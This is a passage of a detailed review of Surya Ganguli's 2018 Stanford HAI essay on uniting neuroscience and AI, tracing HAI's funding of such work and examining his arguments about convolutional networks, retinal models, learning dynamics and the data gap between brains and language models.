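# Surya Ganguli's 2018 essay on understanding biological intelligence and creating artificial intelligence

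## The essay and its place in Stanford HAI's first research agenda

*The intertwined quest for understanding biological intelligence and creating artificial intelligence* is an essay by Surya Ganguli, a Stanford physicist and neuroscientist who uses mathematical methods from physics to study both brains and artificial networks. It appeared on 4 December 2018 on the blog of Stanford's Human-Centered AI initiative (HAI), which the university had announced less than two months earlier. Ganguli argues that people who study intelligence in brains and people who build it in machines are working on two halves of one problem and will make more progress together. He was one of the small group of professors who set up HAI, and the essay ends with a plan for Stanford that describes what one branch of the new initiative meant to do.

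The essay compares brains with artificial neural networks throughout. A human brain has, by Ganguli's figures, 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, the junctions through which one neuron influences another. An artificial neural network is a computing system loosely modelled on the brain and made of many simple units. Each unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and passes on an output. Each weight corresponds to a synapse but is just a single number. Training a network means setting its weights through experience. In the kind of training Ganguli mostly had in mind, a computer feeds the network an example, compares the output with the correct answer, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this for a very large number of examples. Brains also learn by changing the strength of their synapses, but how a brain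 finds the right ones to change is one of the open questions Ganguli raises.

Ganguli begins with about a dozen ideas that AI took from neuroscience, psychology and linguistics, including the neural network itself and a method of learning from reward that came out of experiments on animal conditioning. He then turns to what AI researchers might still learn from brains: how they trace a mistake back to particular synapses, what the molecular machinery inside each synapse is for, why evolution divided the brain into specialised parts, how people learn from so few labelled examples, how babies form and test expectations about the physical world, and how the whole brain runs on 20 watts. He also describes a problem that both fields share. Researchers can train networks whose internal activity looks strikingly like recordings from real brain regions, but they cannot yet explain how either kind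 of network produces its behaviour. Ganguli hopes for general laws that would cover both, much as aerodynamics covers both birds and planes even though planes don't flap their wings. The essay ends with the plan for Stanford.

In 2026 Ganguli published a successor to the essay in *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. He restates some of the arguments and revises others. That article is the best guide to his current views.

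### One founding idea out of three

*Opening the Gate* (Stanford HAI, 2019), by HAI's founding directors, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and the philosopher and former Stanford provost John Etchemendy, traces the institute to a conversation in Li's driveway in the summer of 2016. Li was worried that nearly everyone building AI came from mathematics, computer science or engineering, and she wanted to bring the humanities and social thinking into technology. HAI did not start from neuroscience, although both directors write that they had spent their careers trying to discover how the mind works. Ganguli joined later, along with a bioengineer, an economist and a political scientist, after Li had begun to develop the plan with two computer scientists, James Landay and Christopher Manning.

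By the public announcement on 18 October 2018, the study of human intelligence was at the top of the research agenda. In Stanford HAI's *Introducing Stanford's Human-Centered AI Initiative* (2018), Li and Etchemendy derive the whole programme from three ideas. AI should take on more of the "versatility, nuance, and depth of the human intellect". Continuing study of AI's effects on society should accompany and guide its development. Its purpose should be to enhance people's humanity, not diminish or replace it.

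Ganguli's essay is about the first of these ideas and hardly discusses the other two. He describes its aims as those of "one focus area" of the initiative, "generating new AI systems inspired by human intelligence". Most of what the institute went on to do concerned law, medicine, work, bias and public policy, so the essay does not represent HAI's agenda as a whole.

When HAI formally launched as an institute in March 2019, Li and Etchemendy kept the three ideas but reordered them so that the capitalised words Human, Augment and Intelligence spelled out the institute's initials. They also made the link to Ganguli's subject explicit, writing that intelligence with the flexibility and depth of our own "will require inspiration from neuroscience, psychology and cognitive science". Their claim that such inspiration is necessary, rather than merely helpful, is close to the one Ganguli had made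 three months earlier.

### What Ganguli asked of the university

Ganguli made three requests in the essay. The first was for a new research community in which computer scientists and engineers would work alongside neuroscientists, psychologists and cognitive scientists, while mathematicians, physicists and statisticians looked for the general principles. Ganguli named existing Stanford centres that HAI would work with, including the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Lab and the neuroscience institute now called the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute.

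He also wanted to protect that community from pressure for quick results, which he blamed equally on government grants and industry funding. Universities more often present public money as a way to avoid such pressure from industry. Li and Etchemendy had made a milder version of his argument in October, when they compared HAI's work to the Large Hadron Collider and the Hubble telescope and pledged research "with no promise of a commercial product".

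Ganguli's third request concerned students, whom he hoped to train to combine parts of the computer scientist, the neurobiologist, the psychologist and the mathematical theorist "in the same brain". The fellowships HAI announced at its launch were instead in ethics, journalism, international security and engineering.

### Counting the seed grants

HAI's early seed grants, small awards for speculative projects, give a rough measure of how much of this work the institute paid for. The count depends on the criterion used. The figures below include a project only if it studies how a brain or a mind works, and if building an artificial system that works in a similar way is part of its method or a stated purpose. They exclude projects that use AI to treat or scan the brain and studies of what people think about AI.

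Stanford HAI's *2018 Seed Grant Recipients* lists the 25 first-round projects only by title and names. One that might fit the essay's theme is "Adversarial Examples for Humans", by Gregory Valiant and Noah Goodman. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often very slightly, to make a network give a wrong answer, and the title suggests a search for inputs that fool people in a comparable way. The title doesn't show whether the project aimed to improve AI. Other projects on the list cover topics such as refugee placement, exoskeletons and the mapping of schistosomiasis. A project on imaging Alzheimer's disease concerns the brain, but it is medical research.

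The 2019 round is easier to judge because Stanford HAI (2019) published abstracts. HAI chose 29 projects from 143 applications, and two clearly meet the criterion.

"Learning to Play" brought together twelve researchers from psychology, computer science and electrical engineering under the psychologist Daniel Yamins. It focused on the first two years of life, when infants begin to direct their own movement, turn their attention to whatever interests them most and handle objects inventively. The team contrasted infants with even the most advanced robots of the day, which people had to teach what to do in every new situation. They planned to build artificial agents that explore out of curiosity and to use them as precise models of infant development, so that the same software would be both a theory of the child and a more capable machine. Ganguli had a particular reason to welcome the project,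 because he had cited earlier work on curious agents by four of its members, including Li, as an example of what AI could gain from studying basic drives.

"Multi-modal Inference in Brains, Minds, and Machines" was a smaller project, with four investigators from psychology, statistics and neuroscience. It started from the idea that people have mental models of the physical world and run them like simulations to infer what has happened or predict what will happen. The researchers planned to study how people combine sight and sound in such reasoning. They would use eye-tracking to see where people look while they simulate a scene, functional MRI (which measures blood flow in the brain) to study how people simulate sounds, and studies of young children to learn how the ability develops. The abstract ends with the hope of a "foundation for smarter, more human-like AI technology".

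Three other projects come close. One team trained networks to recognise the musical rhythm a person was imagining, using electrical activity from the scalp, but the goal was a brain-controlled drum machine and eventually stroke rehabilitation. Another modelled how training children's sense of their fingers affects their mathematics, with the aim of helping teaching. A third studied the "folk theories" people hold about AI systems, and hoped to build systems that adapt to them. This project did study minds to improve AI, but it looked at users' beliefs about machines rather than at how thinking works.

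| Seed round | Projects funded | Clearly meet the criterion | Doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 25 | 0 | 1 |
| 2019 | 29 | 2 | 3 |
| Both | 54 | 2 | 4 |

Even with every doubtful case included, the total is six of 54 projects, or about one in nine. Only two, or one in 27, are clear cases, and both fall under the essay's heading on babies and their models of the world. No seed grant in either round addressed the synapse, the brain's division into parts or its energy efficiency.

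The seed grants probably understate HAI's support for research joining AI and neuroscience. At the launch, Li and Etchemendy wrote that faculty had begun roughly 50 HAI-funded projects, and their first example was research joining the two fields on "sensory feedback, biological efficiency and memory". Nothing in the two seed lists fits that description well, so HAI probably supported such work by another route. The seed grants are also a poor measure of HAI's enthusiasm, because the institute could choose only among the proposals it received, and the subjects of the 114 it turned down in 2019 are not public. Still, they are the only part of the early funding that can be counted project by project, and far fewer of them fit the first founding idea than either of the other two.

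The seed programme was also an odd match for Ganguli's second request. HAI described the grants as support for ambitious and speculative ideas "with the objective of getting initial results". Researchers could therefore apply without having results already, but the grants did little for anyone whose work needed ten years.

### The 2020 conference

HAI returned to the subject on 7 October 2020 with "Triangulating Intelligence", a one-day online conference on the intersection of neuroscience, psychology and AI. Ganguli and Manning, by then both associate directors of HAI, hosted it. They explained its purpose two weeks earlier in an interview, Stanford HAI's *Seeking the Next Generation of Intelligent Machines* (2020).

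Manning said that HAI had made "several big bets" at its formation on ways to link people and AI. He described this one as a bet that machines would come closer to human reasoning, common sense and flexibility only if researchers looked again to biology. Part of his reason was that AI and cognitive science had been close from the 1970s through the 1990s but had drifted apart over the following two decades. Ganguli said that researchers were training large networks on large amounts of data, that the results were not very robust, and that nobody knew whether making the networks bigger was like "building a tree to get to the moon", which would show measurable progress without ever reaching the goal. He left the question open, but his reference in the same interview to the "Kool-Aid of deep learning" strongly suggests that he was skeptical of this approach.

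The talks gave his side some support. Stanford HAI later reported that Matthew Botvinick of the AI company DeepMind described evidence that the brain represents a possible reward as a spread of outcomes rather than a simple yes or no, and said that AI systems could learn to make decisions in a similar way. Yamins described how neural networks serve as models of the visual system and how observations of infants inform AI. But Chelsea Finn, who works on robot learning, reported that robots generalise better when they train on broader and more varied data, and her team was helping to build a shared collection of 15 million video frames to provide it. Her finding supports the case for larger datasets at least as much as the case for studying brains.

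By the time of the conference, undergraduates in Symbolic Systems, a Stanford programme that had combined computation, philosophy and cognitive science since 1986, could choose a concentration in human-centred AI. Its classes covered digital ethics, the politics of algorithms and AI design. Students who wanted to become the combined neurobiologists and theorists Ganguli had in mind would have needed other training, perhaps through the interdisciplinary fellowships of the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute.

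### Grants from 2022 to 2026

In 2022, HAI and Wu Tsai made their first joint awards, which were specifically for work combining neuroscience and AI. Julia Diaz reported that four teams shared $500,000. The project by Kwabena Boahen and Andreas Tolias fits the essay closely. They planned to use a detailed reconstruction of a cubic millimetre of brain tissue to learn how dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs, decode patterns of incoming signals. They hoped this would help bring the brain's energy efficiency to computer chips. The other three projects were medical and covered stroke rehabilitation at home, speech for people who cannot speak, and tracking Parkinson's disease through eye movements. Landay said the two institutes favoured proposals that showed how "initial results will catalyze further support". A team that achieved this would soon return to the outside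 funders from whom Ganguli had wanted to protect it.

The next call for Stanford HAI's *HAI and Wu Tsai Neuro Partnership Grant*, with a deadline in January 2026, limited funding to $125,000 for one year. It required at least two lead investigators with different expertise, whose project had to achieve more than either field could alone. This requirement made Ganguli's first request a condition of eligibility. HAI announced the results on 11 November 2026 under the headline "Research Teams Mine the Intersection of Neuroscience and AI". Of the three aims in its summary, only improving AI models "with inspiration from human experience" was the aim of the 2018 focus area. The other two are better treatment of psychiatric disease and an understanding of brain development.

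HAI's largest awards, the Hoffman-Yee grants, come closer to the patient funding that Ganguli asked for. According to Stanford HAI's *Hoffman-Yee Research Grants*, a team can receive up to $500,000 in its first year and up to $2 million more over the next two. Teams must compete for the second part, so even these grants give them about a year to show results. According to *Four Research Teams Awarded New Hoffman-Yee Grant Funding*, an earlier round supported work on retrieval-enhanced models, sparse signalling and 3D nanofabrication, with the aim of making AI cheaper to train and less polluting. This work addresses the essay's energy problem through both software and hardware. Among the six projects in *2024 Hoffman-Yee Grant Recipients*, one title, "A Multidimensional Odyssey into the Human Mind", suggests the study of minds; the others include work on genomics, drug discovery and police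 body cameras. In November 2026 HAI gave seven new teams a total of $3.5 million for work across "medicine, science, law and education".

The official wording has barely changed. Stanford University's *2026 Hoffman-Yee Grant, Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* still lists "Intelligence" first among the focus areas and defines it as technology inspired by the depth and versatility of human intelligence. The seed programme, now in its eighth year, also still names it as one of three priorities. Stanford HAI's *Collaborative Coding, Better Scaling, Health Tracking* (2026) reports that 272 teams competed for 29 awards worth $2.17 million in total, or about $75,000 each. The three projects it describes are on social-science simulation, childhood pneumonia in Ethiopia and software for physics.

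People at Stanford now argue in public about the premise. At a symposium in October 2024, panellists discussed whether AI still needs neuroscience. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute conceded in its account that the sceptics had a good example in the transformer, the design behind large language models. The transformer does not obviously resemble a brain network, although it draws partly on psychological research on attention. Landay, by then co-director of HAI, took a very different view from the sceptics.

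Stanford's most ambitious recent effort to bring the disciplines together has a different goal from the one Ganguli set for HAI. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes a consortium of neuroscientists, computer scientists and clinicians planning ten large experimental campaigns. In the first, volunteers watch and listen to natural scenes, make memory judgments and describe what they experienced, while one kind of scanner records where the brain is active and another records how that activity changes over time. The researchers will use machine learning to turn the data into a predictive model of the human brain. They promise benefits for neuroscience and patients, but not better AI.

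## The argument that the sciences of brain and machine must advance together

Ganguli's plan for Stanford depends on an argument that runs through his essay for Stanford HAI, although he never sets it out in one place. It has three premises:

1. AI took its main ideas from the study of brains and minds.
2. Neuroscientists and AI researchers now face the same problem: they have networks that work, and they cannot explain how.
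3. General laws govern how intelligence arises in networks of neurons, whether biological or artificial.

Ganguli concludes that the two sciences should advance together, but he puts this more firmly in some places than in others. He writes at one point that the fields "may advance hand in hand" and at another that finding the laws "requires the concerted effort of many investigators". The evidence is much better for the weaker claim, that the fields may advance together.

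### Where AI's ideas came from

Ganguli's most detailed historical example is the convolutional network, the dominant design in machine vision when he wrote. A convolutional layer slides a small filter, which is a grid of weights, across an image and records how well the filter matches at each position. A filter 15 pixels square fits in 1,296 positions on an image 50 pixels square. Because the filter uses the same 225 weights at every position, the network learns only 225 numbers instead of the 291,600 that a separate filter for each position would need. Later layers apply filters to the output of earlier ones in the same way, and a step called pooling keeps only the strongest response in each neighbourhood.

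Ganguli traces each of these parts to a discovery about the brain. The visual areas form a hierarchy, which suggested using many layers. Neighbouring points in the visual field map to neighbouring points in the visual cortex, which led to convolution. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from the visual cortex of cats and found "simple" cells that respond to light in one place and "complex" cells that tolerate some change of position, a finding that motivated pooling.

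In *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, the cognitive scientist Samuel Gershman (2024) returns to Hubel and Wiesel's papers and finds that convolutional networks contradicted their data from the start. Sliding one filter across an image amounts to assuming that all the cells in a layer have the same receptive field (the patch of the visual field to which a cell responds), only shifted. In 1959 Hubel and Wiesel reported simple cells whose receptive fields differed in layout and ranged from 4 to 10 degrees across. Of the 45 cells they tested with each eye, 36 responded to only one eye. Kunihiko Fukushima nevertheless built the assumption of identical filters into his neocognitron of 1980, the ancestor of modern convolutional networks. The brain did suggest layers and local filters, but identical filters, which went against the biology, were among the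 most useful ingredients because they reduced the number of weights.

The method of learning from reward on Ganguli's list is temporal difference learning. The learner keeps an estimate $V$ of how much reward will follow each situation. When it moves from situation $s$ to situation $s'$ and collects a reward $r$, it computes an error,

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. It then shifts $V(s)$ slightly in the direction of $\delta$. If a bell always comes before food, the estimate for the moment just before the food rises first. The estimate for the bell rises next, because the bell now leads to a moment with a high estimate. An animal in a classical conditioning experiment also comes to expect food when it hears the bell.

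Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who developed temporal difference learning, wrote about conditioning in 1981 and again in 1990. Gershman points out that they drew on largely the same experiments both times, yet only the later publication uses the method. Their understanding of the engineering problem had changed in between. This is good evidence that the animal data were not enough to produce the algorithm, but weaker evidence that Sutton and Barto could have done without the data, since they had been trying to explain how animals learn all along.

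The claim about dropout is harder to defend. Dropout switches off a random selection of units for each training example, so that no unit can depend on particular other units and the network is less likely to memorise its training data. Ganguli writes that the randomness of real neurons inspired it. In their 2014 paper, Nitish Srivastava, Geoffrey Hinton and the method's other inventors gave a motivation from evolutionary biology rather than neuroscience, citing a theory of why sexual reproduction evolved. Sex breaks up combinations of genes in every generation, so a gene does best if it is useful alongside a random selection of others. The inventors wanted their units to be useful in the same way.

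In 2018, Ganguli listed the Hopfield network, a model of how a group of neurons can store a memory and recover it from a fragment, as a contribution from theoretical neuroscience. In his *Daedalus* article *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, Ganguli (2026) uses the same network to illustrate how physics shaped AI, because John Hopfield built it by analogy with magnetic systems. Both descriptions are fair, but the newer one fits Gershman's broader objection that researchers cannot derive a computational principle from a neural recording alone, because they need a theory to know which details matter. Neurobiologists took many of their theories from outside biology, including information theory from communications engineering and models of memory from statistical mechanics.

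*Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2022) makes a stronger claim than the essay. It calls neuroscience "an essential driver of progress" in AI and concludes that faster progress requires investment in NeuroAI, research that joins the two fields. Its 27 authors include Ganguli and Yann LeCun, who built the first practical convolutional network in 1989. The paper proposes an "embodied Turing test", which an artificial animal passes if nobody can tell its behaviour from the real animal's. An artificial beaver, for example, would have to build a dam. The paper argues that perception and movement took hundreds of millions of years to evolve and abstract thought took very little time, so a machine with an animal's abilities would already be most of the way to human intelligence.

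Gershman disputes the history behind this programme, and Zador and colleagues help his case by conceding that AI's borrowings often come from decades-old findings and that exchange between the fields has become far less common. They blame a shortage of people trained in both subjects, which may also explain why convolutional networks came so long after Hubel and Wiesel's discoveries. But we would equally expect such a delay if the biological findings were of little use until engineers had the computing power and training methods to apply them.

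Gershman sees a smaller role for neuroscience, as a check for convergence. If engineers propose an algorithm and neuroscientists later find evidence of it in the brain, that is a good clue that the algorithm is on the right track, at least for human-like intelligence. Temporal difference learning is an example, because researchers linked it to dopamine after the algorithm already existed. Gershman's own example is randomness, which engineers use to explore options and estimate probabilities. Noise in neurons may serve similar purposes. He considers convergence neither necessary nor sufficient for a good algorithm. His argument gives another reason for caution. If neuroscientists can find only what they already have a theory of, they will tend to look for the algorithms engineers have given them, and some of the agreement will result from where they looked.

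The historical premise is therefore loosely true. Research on brains and animals gave AI some of its problems and several rough designs, while engineers, physicists and mathematicians did most of the inventing. This history is a reason to keep the two fields in contact, but only weak evidence that AI will stall if they separate.

### Predicting a retina and explaining one

Ganguli's evidence for the second premise is the set of artificial networks whose activity resembles that of real brain regions.

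To make such a network, researchers usually train it on a task, such as naming the objects in photographs, without giving it any data from brains. They then show the same pictures to the network and to an animal, and look for a weighted combination of the network's units that matches the activity of each recorded neuron. If the match also holds for pictures they didn't use to find that combination, the network predicts the neuron. Ganguli cites successes of this general kind for vision, hearing, decision-making and movement. But in early visual areas, according to Gershman, even sophisticated models predict activity only slightly better than an untrained network does, so most of their success there can't come from what they learned.

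Ganguli's own group used a different method to study the retina, fitting the network directly to recordings. In *Deep Learning Models of the Retinal Response to Natural Scenes*, McIntosh, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2017) showed salamander retinas natural images, jittered to imitate small eye movements. They recorded from ganglion cells, which carry the retina's output to the brain, and trained a convolutional network to predict when those cells would fire. With 25 minutes of data, the network predicted new responses better than a standard single-filter model did with 60 minutes, even though the network had about 150,000 parameters and the simpler model about 4,000.

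*Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes* (Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues, 2023) describes a later version of the network with three layers. The first two layers each have eight types of model cell, and the third has one output for each recorded ganglion cell. Three layers are the fewest one might expect to need, because signals pass through three strong thresholds in the retina. The researchers trained the network on about 54 minutes of recordings and tested it on a separate one-minute sequence shown to the retina five to ten times. Across 26 ganglion cells, its accuracy came close to the limit set by the cells' own variability.

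More surprisingly, the model also resembled a retina internally. The team had recordings from 43 interneurons, the cells between the light receptors and the ganglion cells, taken from other retinas and never used in training. The best-matching model cell correlated with each of them about as well as the best-matching real interneuron did. The model also reproduced seven of eight retinal effects that researchers had discovered with artificial stimuli such as flashes and moving bars. It failed to reproduce the eighth, a sensitivity to objects that move against their background, but new models trained on films of swimming fish, which contain that kind of motion, showed the effect.

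The model's likeness to the retina is limited. Of the 26 ganglion cells, 17 were of a single type. A model cell can excite some cells and inhibit others, which most real retinal cells cannot do. The model also lacks the direct connections by which some interneurons bypass the middle layer.

Even a model that perfectly matched the brain's responses would leave open the main question of how the brain produces them. In *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience*, Tanaka, Nayebi and colleagues (2019) warn that using a deep network to predict a brain region's responses may only replace one black box with another. They want to know which parts of the network produce a given response, whether the retina produces it the same way, and what new experiment would settle that question.

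Their test case was the omitted stimulus response. When a light flashes in a steady rhythm and then skips a flash, some ganglion cells fire a burst at about the time they would have responded to the missing flash. To find the cause, the team used a machine learning method called integrated gradients. They turned the stimulus up gradually from a blank grey screen, measured at each step how much a small change in each model cell would alter the output, and added up the results. This divides the predicted firing rate exactly among 10,368 cells in the first layer. Because the flashes were the same across the whole screen, the team could combine the cells' contributions into eight totals, one for each cell type. Three types were enough to reproduce the burst and its timing. One was an OFF type, which responds when light dims, and two were ON types, which respond when it brightens.

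The 2023 analysis also arrived at three types, but this time two were OFF and one was ON. Each reduced circuit reproduces the effect and agrees with drug experiments suggesting that ON cells are necessary. So even after careful analysis of a model that predicts well, more than one mechanism remains possible, and only further recordings from real retinas can decide between them. For other effects, such as the retina's ability to anticipate a moving bar, the model's mechanism broadly agreed with what physiologists had already proposed, which gives some reason to trust the method.

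*A chromatic feature detector in the retina signals visual context changes* distinguishes how a retina computes something from why it does so. A network fitted to recordings can help explain only how, because it reproduces whatever the retina does, useful or not. To learn why, researchers need to train networks on a goal, such as efficient coding, and see whether retina-like features appear.

In 2018 Ganguli wanted explanations of neural networks mainly because he expected them to lead to better networks, and because he thought doctors and judges would refuse to use systems whose decisions they couldn't understand. By 2026 he had added a more urgent reason. He writes that AI's abilities and weaknesses are both largely mysterious, and that a deeper science is necessary to make it trustworthy, robust and "aligned with human needs".

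The two fields share this problem, but AI researchers can experiment more easily. They can read every unit in a network, change any weight and run the experiment again, while a neuroscientist records from a small sample of cells and often gets one chance. Artificial networks are therefore excellent for developing methods to use on brains, and in the retina work neuroscience did borrow from AI. The same easy access gives AI researchers less reason to wait for help from neuroscience.

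### Birds, planes and laws of intelligence

Ganguli answers people who think AI can ignore biology by comparing birds and planes, which obey the same laws of aerodynamics. He writes that they solve the problem of thrust very differently, birds by flapping and planes with engines, but solve the problem of lift in exactly the same way, with a curved wing that produces higher pressure below and lower pressure above. He suggests that brains and machines may likewise share some solutions and differ in others.

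Ganguli's account of lift needs a correction. The pressure difference is real, but it doesn't require a curved wing. A flat plate produces lift if it meets the air at a slight upward angle, and aerobatic planes with symmetrical wings fly upside down. Any wing that produces lift pushes air downwards, and the pressure difference is part of the same process. Lift and thrust are also harder to separate in a flapping bird, whose wings provide both, but Ganguli limits his comparison to gliding birds, for which it holds. If anything, the correction supports his argument, since the principle that birds and planes share is more general than the wing shape he names.

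The next step does not follow, because researchers can discover a law that covers two kinds of system by studying only one. Thermodynamics applies to muscles as well as steam engines, and its founders learned much of it from engines. If a law of intelligence is universal, researchers could discover it in whichever system is easier to take apart, which is currently the artificial one. They need both systems to show that the law is universal, because a regularity that appears in every artificial network might be a side effect of how engineers train them, and brains are the obvious place to check.

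This premise gives theorists a strong reason to study brains and machines together, but it gives engineers a much weaker one. The premise is also a conjecture. Engineers can use the laws of aerodynamics to calculate the forces on a wing, whereas Ganguli writes only that laws of intelligence "may also exist".

### How a simple network learns categories

One candidate for such a law comes from Ganguli's own research. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2019) offers an explanation of why children tend to learn broad categories before narrow ones, based on a neural network simple enough to solve exactly. The network takes an item, such as a canary, as input and outputs a list of predicted properties, such as "can fly". It has one hidden layer, so a signal passes through two sets of weights. The network is linear, so each unit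 only adds up its weighted inputs. It learns by backpropagation, the standard method of adjusting weights to reduce errors.

The researchers divide the training data into patterns, each of which links a group of items to a group of properties. In a world of canaries, salmon, oaks and roses, one pattern separates animals from plants and another separates the canary from the salmon. Each pattern has a strength $s$, which measures how much of the data it accounts for. (Mathematically, $s$ is a singular value of the matrix of correlations between items and properties.) If $a$ is the amount of the pattern that the network has learned so far, then

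$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s-a), \qquad a(t)=\frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau}-1+s/a_0}.$$

Here $a_0$ is the tiny initial value of $a$, and $\tau$ sets the unit of time. The equation on the left gives the speed of learning, and the one on the right is its solution. The speed depends on what the network has already learned multiplied by what remains. Learning is very slow at first because each set of weights multiplies the signal by nearly zero, so improving one has little effect while the other is still so small. Learning then speeds up quickly, and slows again as $a$ approaches $s$. The same three researchers had already described these long plateaus and sudden improvements in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013).

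If a pattern starts at a small value $\epsilon$, the time it takes to come within $\epsilon$ of full strength is approximately

$$t = \frac{\tau}{s}\ln\frac{s}{\epsilon}.$$

The logarithm changes slowly, so learning time is roughly proportional to $1/s$, and a pattern of strength 4 takes about a quarter as long to learn as one of strength 1. The table gives the times in units of $\tau$, along with those for a network with no hidden layer.

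| Network | Starting value | Strength 4 | Strength 1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | 0.001 | 2.07 | 6.91 | 0.30 |
| One hidden layer | 0.000001 | 3.80 | 13.82 | 0.28 |
| No hidden layer | 0.001 | 8.29 | 6.91 | 1.20 |

The ratio approaches one quarter as the starting value shrinks. In the first row, the network has learned only about 6% of the weak pattern by the time it finishes learning the strong one, so it learns in stages. Without a hidden layer, the advantage disappears and the network learns all its patterns at about the same time.

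Broad distinctions are usually stronger, because more properties separate animals from plants than birds from fish. The network therefore learns to tell animals from plants first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally one item from another. According to Saxe and colleagues, psychologists have long argued that infants and children develop concepts in this order. The theory also explains why children sometimes believe things that no one could have taught them, such as that worms have bones. Partway through training, the network similarly predicts more strongly that salmon can fly, because it has learned to associate flying with animals but has not yet learned what separates birds from fish. The prediction weakens once the network learns that difference.

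The result is impressive for such a small model, but it matches children's learning only qualitatively. The researchers did not measure what a group of children had seen and then predict when they would learn each category. The order in which the model learns categories also depends on the data. In the standard version, the broadest category always comes first, whereas people learn middle-level names such as "bird" faster than "animal" or "robin". Saxe and colleagues show that a different pattern of similarities would favour the middle level, and they suggest that naming, which children do at a later age, may not conflict with the order seen earlier in development. Both replies are reasonable, but because the theory allows either order, testing it properly requires independent measurements of a child's surroundings.

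The exact solution also assumes tabula rasa training, which starts from small random weights, and Ganguli argues in the essay that brains don't start that way. The most basic limit is linearity. A linear network with many layers can compute only what a single layer can, so it cannot learn a rule as simple as "one or the other but not both". *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) partly extends the theory past this limit by using modules built from linear networks to analyse a common kind of nonlinear network. Saxe and colleagues write that the phenomena their model captures "barely scratch the surface of semantic cognition", and they list what it leaves out, including causal reasoning, understanding other minds and adjusting to context.

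## The gaps between brains and machines in data, energy and robustness

Ganguli thinks engineers have reason to study brains in particular, even if brains and machines obey some of the same laws, because brains remain far better at some things. In his *Daedalus* article, he names three: data efficiency (how little experience a learner needs), energy efficiency (how little energy a computation takes) and robustness (continuing to answer correctly when inputs are unusual, altered or chosen to mislead). His 2018 essay for Stanford HAI compares brains and machines on data and energy but has no section on robustness.

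Other researchers have drawn up a similar list. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation held a workshop for about 70 researchers and programme managers. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026), which reports on the workshop, identifies three gaps: AI copes badly with the physical world, learns in a limited way that leaves it brittle, and wastes energy and data. Ganguli's list doesn't include physical skill. Many of the participants work on brain-inspired robots, algorithms or chips, so their agreement with him is weaker evidence than agreement from people with no stake in NeuroAI would be.

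### From labels to words

In 2018 Ganguli illustrated the data gap by asking how long a person would need to get through a machine's training data. The last row of the table gives a different count for his third case.

| Training data | Pace for a person | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 11,940 hours of transcribed speech | 2 hours a day | 16 years |
| 4.9 million games of Go | 450 games a day | 30 years |
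| About 10 million answers to questions about images | 100 answers a day | 274 years |
| The 760,000 questions behind those answers | 100 questions a day | 21 years |

His arithmetic is right, but he gets 274 years by counting answers rather than questions. The dataset has about 13 answers per question because several people answered each one. A learner who saw each question once would finish in 21 years.

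The speech example also shows a smaller gap than it seems to, because the recogniser was trained on roughly as many words as a teenager has heard. At 150 words a minute, its 11,940 hours of speech contain about 107 million words, and a 13-year-old may have encountered about 100 million, according to *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026). But the recogniser was also given a transcript of every sentence, whereas children understand speech years before they can read. The gap in this case was in labels, the correct answers that people attach to training examples.

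AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, needed no human labels because it learned by playing against itself, and the rules of the game determined who had won. It needed an enormous amount of practice, but it started from random play, whereas a human beginner has teachers and centuries of recorded games to learn from.

Ganguli hoped to narrow the gap with unsupervised learning (learning from unlabelled data), transfer learning (using what one task has taught on another) and curriculum design (choosing the order of lessons). The first two soon achieved much of what he wanted. To pretrain a language model, developers feed a network ordinary text, have it assign a probability to every possible next word, and adjust its weights to make the actual next word more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because the next word serves as the answer. With comparatively little further training, the same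 network can translate, summarise and answer questions. Ganguli had expected such advances to need a deeper mathematical understanding of how people and animals learn, but the methods worked before researchers had one, and by his own account they still barely understand why.

Pretraining eased the shortage of labels but requires a huge number of words. Ganguli's figures for 2026 are about ten trillion words for a large language model and 100 million for a person, a ratio of 100,000. He calculates that a person would need 240,000 years to read as many words as the model, which is about right at 240 words a minute for eight hours a day. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* describes the usual gap as three to four orders of magnitude (1,000 to 10,000 times), but its example of Meta's Llama 3, which trained on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), supports Ganguli's figure.

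### What else people learn from

The obvious objection is that words are only a small part of a person's experience, because children also see, touch and move. Zador, Fellous and colleagues give the example of "heavy", which a child learns after months of picking things up and a language model learns only from the words that appear around it.

Ganguli accepts that sight and action matter but doubts that they explain enough. He asks how watching more scenes and objects could have enabled "the collective human mind" to get from Newton to Einstein in ten generations. This reply shifts the comparison from individuals to humanity, so it must also count humanity's collective experience. Between them, 100,000 people have encountered ten trillion words. Ganguli also calls this kind of leap uniquely human, which is harder to maintain now that, as Zador, Fellous and colleagues acknowledge, language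 models solve open problems in mathematics. A better reply would be that people born blind also learn to speak and reason without reading trillions of words, so sight alone can't make up the difference, although touch, action and conversation might.

Evolution is a more serious difficulty, because 500 million years of vertebrate history could count as training that each newborn inherits. Ganguli answered in *Neuroscience and AI*, a podcast interview with Nicholas Weiler, that DNA has too few bits to specify an adult brain's wiring, so most of what the brain knows must come from experience. A rough calculation supports him on the wiring. The human genome has about three billion letters of two bits each, or six billion bits. Naming the target of each of 100 trillion synapses among 100 billion neurons would take about 37 bits per synapse, or 3.7 quadrillion bits, which is about 600,000 times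 what the genome can hold.

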